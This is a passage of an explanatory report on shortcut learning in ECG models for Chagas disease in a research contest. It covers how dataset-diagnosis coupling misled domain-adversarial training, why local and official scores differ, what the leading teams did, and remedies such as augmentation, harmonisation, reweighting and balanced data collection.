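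Partial coupling causes a milder version of the problem. In the first section's example, 40% of patients at hospital A were sick and 5% at hospital B. If the encoder's output contained no information about the hospital, the model would have to call the same share r of patients positive at both. Its error rate would be at least |0.40 − r| at A and at least |r − 0.05| at B, so the two rates would add up to at least 0.35, however clear the signs of disease were. With complete coupling they would add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing.

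### Four classes instead of two

Dong and colleagues saw that reversal could suppress real signs of disease, so they split each dataset by whether experts had called the ECG normal:

| Class | ECGs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chagas, normal ECG | 286 | 1.2% |
| Chagas, abnormal ECG | 1,345 | 5.7% |
| No Chagas, normal ECG | 9,514 | 40.6% |
| No Chagas, abnormal ECG | 12,285 | 52.4% |

The diagnosis head now also had to separate normal from abnormal ECGs. Both datasets contain both kinds, so the reversed gradient pushes the encoder much less to discard this distinction. But every Chagas ECG still came from SaMi-Trop and every other ECG from PTB-XL, so Chagas status, which mattered for the contest, still matched the dataset exactly. If the encoder had discarded all information about the dataset and kept only whether an ECG was abnormal, it would have scored about 0.07 on these data.

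The final model was the one with the best local score among those whose features made the dataset hard to recognise. These two criteria conflict, because any model that separates the two diagnoses in these data also separates the two datasets. The best fold's AUROC of 0.883 for Chagas is also its AUROC for recognising SaMi-Trop.

### Why 0.824 and 0.173 are not comparable

FjordNet averaged 0.824 in five-fold cross-validation on its own training data. Its official test score was 0.173, which put it 31st of 41 ranked teams. The two figures can't both be the contest's score measured on similar terms, so they don't show that the model lost four-fifths of its performance on new patients.

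About 7% of FjordNet's own ECGs were positive (1,631 of 23,430). The top 5% contains only 1,171 ECGs, so even a perfect model would find only 1,171 of the 1,631 positives, a recall (the share of positives found) of 0.72. The local figure of 0.824 must have been calculated differently. Dong and colleagues describe it as recall, but it may be the share of top-ranked ECGs that were positive. In that case, the model would have found about 59% of the infected patients.

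Even without this problem, the scores would come from different patients. In its *cinc paper checklist*, PhysioNet asks teams to point out that cross-validation results on the training data aren't comparable to official scores.

In their preprint, Dong and colleagues gave a third figure, 0.270, as the hidden test score. Teams had to submit preprints before Reyna and colleagues released the final scores, so this was probably the score on the hidden validation set, which teams could try several times. The median team scored 0.279 on that set, so FjordNet was about average there. It matched the median of 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil but scored 0.173 on SaMi-Trop 3, well below the median of 0.236. All its scores were above chance.

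Another entry, *Predicting Chagas Disease from ECGs Using Simulator-Augmented DNN-Derived Abnormality Scores*, also used SaMi-Trop as its positives and PTB-XL as its negatives for the final classifier. It scored 0.037 on the hidden validation set, about the same as guessing. But this entry used a random forest on abnormality scores, age and sex, so an age difference between the two datasets could have misled it even without any difference between the ECG machines. Its low score therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training is why FjordNet did better.

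FjordNet could have checked for a shortcut without the hidden data by testing on CODE-15%, which was not used in fine-tuning and has both diagnoses from one source. A model that had only learned to tell SaMi-Trop from PTB-XL would score about 0.05 on it. The wrong labels in CODE-15% would lower a good model's score but would not give a bad model a high one.

### What the hidden test data measured

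The median score was 0.275 on the REDS-II test data, 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3 and 0.100 on ELSA-Brasil. Reyna and colleagues attribute the small drop on SaMi-Trop 3 to different ECG devices and clinical practices. They think the larger drop on ELSA-Brasil is probably because most of its patients had no symptoms and no known heart disease. Many of the REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 patients had heart damage from Chagas.

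This explanation is plausible. The three highest-ranked teams handled the training data differently, yet all scored between 0.118 and 0.129 on ELSA-Brasil. If an infection hasn't affected the heart, an ECG may contain little to detect, and removing artefacts won't help. But ELSA-Brasil also used different machines, so we can't tell from the scores exactly how much of the drop came from the patients.

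A low score can still be useful. ELSA-Brasil has about 280 infected people, so a score of 0.100 means finding about 28 of them, while random testing would find about 14. Reyna and colleagues consider this dataset the closest to a national screening campaign.

In the other two hidden datasets, the organisers added small amounts of noise, applied filters typical of different ECG devices, and resampled the ECGs to different rates. They did this to both positive and negative ECGs, so a filter should not have been a clue to the diagnosis. They also repeated the negative ECGs until only about 2% of the total were positive, as in ELSA-Brasil.

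The filters make the test better at exposing shortcuts. If every ECG in a test set has the same site signature, a model that relies on the signature may shift all its scores by a similar amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. When the filter varies from one ECG to the next, the same model will rank some patients higher and others lower for no medical reason. ELSA-Brasil had no added filters, so they can't explain the low scores there.

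The repeated negatives make the REDS-II scores less precise than they look. The published counts imply that each of the 280 negative test ECGs was included in 48 versions, for a total of 13,440. If a model gives all the versions of an ECG similar scores, 14 high-scoring negatives would fill 672 of the 686 places in the top 5%. A team's result could therefore depend on how its model scored a few healthy people.

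### What the leading teams did

Most of the best teams kept CODE-15% and found ways to handle its unreliable labels. Keeping the dataset may have helped them as much as any method aimed at artefacts, because it gave their models data from infected and uninfected patients from the same source.

The winning entry, *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model* (Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used soft labels, which are training targets between 0 and 1. It set the target at 0.8 for CODE-15% patients who reported Chagas and 0.2 for those who didn't, and kept 1 for SaMi-Trop and 0 for PTB-XL. The third-placed entry, *Managing Label Uncertainty in the Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (González Vázquez, Chou and Hong), based the target for patients with several reports on how many were positive. It also raised the target for patients labelled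 negative who had heart rhythm problems common in Chagas disease.

With soft labels, an uninfected patient has a target of 0.2 in CODE-15% and 0 in PTB-XL, so the winning network could lower its loss by recognising which of the two datasets an ECG came from. This probably did little harm in the contest, which ranked patients within one hidden dataset at a time, but it could matter if doctors compare a model's scores across hospitals.

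Van Santvliet and colleagues also tried to remove two possible false clues, the original sampling rate and mains interference. They resampled every recording to 100 Hz and added artificial mains noise at around 50 or 60 Hz to half of the training examples at random. The noise was meant to stop the model from using the mains frequency to identify the country. A 100 Hz recording can't represent anything above 50 Hz, so the effect of the noise depends on whether they added it before or after resampling, which they don't specify. If they added it afterwards, 60 Hz noise would appear at 40 Hz.

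Their score on the hidden validation set rose from 0.395 to 0.445 between the first submission and the last, but their score on the training data rose only about half as much. They suggest that hidden confounders could explain the difference. The final version included several changes, so the improvement can't be credited to the mains noise alone.

The runners-up, Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues, pretrained their networks on eight million Brazilian ECGs without using any diagnoses (*Transformer–xLSTM Ensembles for ECG-based Chagas Disease Detection*). One of their networks had an AUROC of 0.86 within CODE-15% but 1.00 on SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL. Wrong labels could explain some of the gap, but experts had called 18% of the SaMi-Trop ECGs normal. A network that ranked those patients no better than chance and every other infected patient perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.91. The runners-up's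 network might have detected signs that the experts missed, but a simpler explanation for its score of 1.00 is that it recognised the dataset.

Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026) came fifth without using PTB-XL. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* describes how they pretrained a network to predict blood test results from American ECGs, then fine-tuned it on the two Brazilian datasets. SaMi-Trop still supplied only positives, but its ECGs have the same sampling rate as those in CODE-15% and mostly the same lengths, so there were fewer obvious differences for the network to learn.

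### Two better-placed uses of adversarial training

Adversarial training has a better chance of working when the disease isn't closely tied to one dataset. Wang, Syversen and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*, used it while training a network on CODE-15% and added several outside datasets without their diagnoses. The network learned to detect Chagas from CODE-15% alone, while the adversarial part discouraged it from learning features that identify the dataset. Only 2% of CODE-15% patients are positive, so Chagas is a poor clue to the dataset and the adversarial training puts little pressure on the network to suppress signs of the disease.

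They then fine-tuned on SaMi-Trop positives and negatives from other datasets, so the label was again completely coupled to the dataset. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it scored 0.793 on their own data but 0.231 on the hidden validation set. When they froze the encoder and retrained only the final classifier, the local score fell to 0.627 and the hidden score rose to 0.338. The fully fine-tuned encoder had probably learned to recognise the datasets again.

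With a larger encoder, freezing worked less well than a penalty that kept the features close to their pretrained values (0.254 against 0.294). The published results also don't include a run without the adversarial part, so they can't show how much it contributed. The final model came seventh overall and first on ELSA-Brasil, where it scored 0.164. That score amounts to about 46 infected people, compared with 35 for the overall winner, and chance could explain much of the difference.

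Haidamous and colleagues tried to solve the coupling problem by training their dataset classifier only on Chagas-negative ECGs from CODE-15% and PTB-XL, so that it couldn't use Chagas status to identify the dataset. In principle, this should work whenever at least two sources have patients with the same diagnosis.

Their choice of negatives may have reintroduced the problem. To avoid unreliable self-reports, they counted CODE-15% ECGs as negative only if they were normal, but they counted all PTB-XL ECGs as negative, including more than 12,000 abnormal ones. Every abnormal negative therefore came from PTB-XL, so the reversed gradient would have pushed the encoder to discard information about abnormalities, the main sign of Chagas. When they added adversarial training, the local contest score rose from 0.731 to 0.765, but the F1 score fell from 0.471 to 0.285. The drop fits this explanation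 but doesn't prove it.

They instead blame their official score of 0.144 on freezing the large pretrained ECG network they used, which they think stopped it from adapting to Brazilian ECGs. Freezing helped Wang and colleagues' best model, but its encoder had already learned from Brazilian patients with Chagas labels.

### Why local scores are a poor guide to what works

Removing a shortcut usually lowers the score on data where the shortcut works, so a team that chooses methods by local score may reject the ones that would help elsewhere. Sandelin, Orabe and colleagues left their ECGs unfiltered in *A Cascading Multi-Stage Deep Learning Approach for Detecting Chagas Disease from Electrocardiograms* because filtering had lowered their internal results. The filter may have removed useful medical detail or a clue to which dataset each ECG came from, and either loss could have lowered the internal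 score. They later suspected that their model had overfitted the training set.

| Team | Rank | Main step that could affect source differences | Local score | Hidden validation | Official test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio (Van Santvliet and colleagues) | 1 | added mains noise, resampled to 100 Hz | 0.490 | 0.445 | 0.323 |
| DlaskaLabMUI (Nicolson and colleagues) | 2 | pretrained on Brazilian ECGs | 0.511 | 0.440 | 0.283 |
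| Ahus AIM (Stenhede and Ranjbar) | 5 | left out PTB-XL | 0.439 | 0.412 | 0.269 |
| CinCo Amigos (Wang and colleagues) | 7 | adversarial pretraining, frozen encoder | 0.627 | 0.338 | 0.250 |
| bug busters (Sandelin and colleagues) | 14 | resampled to 400 Hz, no filter | 0.495 | 0.369 | 0.224 |
| FjordNet (Dong and colleagues) | 31 | adversarial training on coupled data | 0.824 | 0.270 | 0.173 |
| DEbuggers (Haidamous and colleagues) | 35 | adversarial training on negatives | 0.585 | 0.350 | 0.144 |

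The local scores come from different mixtures of data, so they aren't comparable across teams. Still, the three teams with the highest local scores had the three lowest scores on the hidden validation set. All three used adversarial training, but the teams differed in so many other ways that the table can't show whether this training helped or hurt.

### Augmentation with device filters

Augmentation means altering training records at random so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. A developer could pass each ECG through a randomly chosen device filter, regardless of the diagnosis. Unlike adversarial training, this can work even when the artefact and the diagnosis are completely coupled, because the developer already knows that a filter's effects aren't signs of disease and builds that knowledge into the training data. It only works for artefacts that somebody has thought of and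 can imitate.

Filters also can't restore detail. Suppose all the sick patients come from a hospital that filters at 150 Hz and all the healthy ones from a hospital that filters at 25 Hz. If the developer applies a 25 Hz filter to a random half of the sick patients' ECGs, the other half still have fine detail that no healthy patient's ECG has. To remove the clue completely, the developer would have to filter every ECG at 25 Hz, which would also remove medical detail.

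Rounding is easier to randomise, because a finely recorded ECG can be rounded more coarsely without losing much medical information. Haidamous and colleagues rounded some training ECGs to between 256 and 1,024 levels. Together with added noise, baseline drift and missing leads, this raised their local score only from 0.712 to 0.731, but a local score is unlikely to show the benefit.

### Statistical harmonisation

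Harmonisation estimates how each source shifts a measurement, then subtracts the shift. ComBat, a common method from gene-expression research, adjusts both the average and the spread of each measurement.

Suppose healthy patients have a QRS height of 1.0 mV, disease adds 0.4 mV, and hospital A's machine reads 0.1 mV too low. If 40% of patients at A and 5% at B are sick, the average measured height is 1.06 mV at A and 1.02 mV at B. Matching the averages would lower A's measurements by 0.04 mV, although they are already too low. The method needs to account for the diagnosis. Healthy patients average 0.9 mV at A and 1.0 mV at B, so the correct adjustment is to add 0.1 mV at A.

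If everyone at A is sick and everyone at B is healthy, the averages are 1.3 and 1.0 mV. The 0.3 mV difference could come entirely from the disease, entirely from the machine, or from any combination of the two, and no calculation on these data can separate the two effects.

Even when the artefact and the disease are only partly coupled, harmonisation corrects only the measurements it is given. Bender and colleagues could still identify the photoacoustic device perfectly after correcting the artefacts they knew about. A new hospital would also have to supply enough records to estimate its own shift before it could use the model.

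### Reweighting rare groups

Reweighting makes patients who don't fit the shortcut count more during training. In the two-hospital example, A has 400 sick and 600 healthy patients, while B has 50 sick and 950 healthy. To give the four groups equal influence, each sick patient at B must count as much as 8 sick patients at A or 19 healthy ones at B. In the weighted data, the hospital no longer predicts the disease.

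The correction now depends heavily on 50 people, and a large network can memorise them. Once it has, their loss is close to zero, so the extra weight has little effect. This is probably why the largest networks in the study by Sagawa and colleagues did worse on rare groups than the smallest one, despite the extra weight.

When dataset and diagnosis are completely coupled, the groups that need extra weight contain no patients. Dong and colleagues weighted their four classes so that a Chagas patient with a normal ECG counted about 43 times as much as an uninfected patient with an abnormal one. This corrected the imbalance between classes, but each class still came from a single dataset, so the dataset still predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

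### Adding datasets and collecting balanced ones

Compton and colleagues' experiments with a second hospital's X-rays suggest that adding data can strengthen a shortcut as well as weaken it. Adding data is safest when the new source has a similar share of sick patients to the existing data, or when there are so many sources that no single one predicts the diagnosis well. A dataset with only one diagnosis, such as PTB-XL in the contest, strengthens the link between source and diagnosis. Such a dataset doesn't always ruin a model, though, since the winning team used PTB-XL and the fifth-placed team did not.

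Balanced collection means recruiting sick and healthy patients in the same proportions from each source, so that the source does not predict the disease. It has the strongest experimental support of these remedies, from the pneumonia cohorts of Zech and colleagues and the photoacoustic experiment of Bender and colleagues.

Sick and healthy patients have to be balanced at the level where the artefacts arise, such as the individual machine. Equal proportions at two hospitals won't help if each records its sick patients on one machine and its healthy patients on another. Balancing an existing dataset by discarding patients also leaves the model less data to learn from, which can lower accuracy.

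The contest's hidden data show that balanced collection is feasible for Chagas disease, because REDS-II has similar numbers of infected and uninfected patients, all blood-tested. The training data lacked uninfected patients recorded in the same clinics and on the same machines as the SaMi-Trop patients. Even a few hundred of them would have made the coupling between machine and disease partial, so that adversarial training, harmonisation and reweighting could separate the two.
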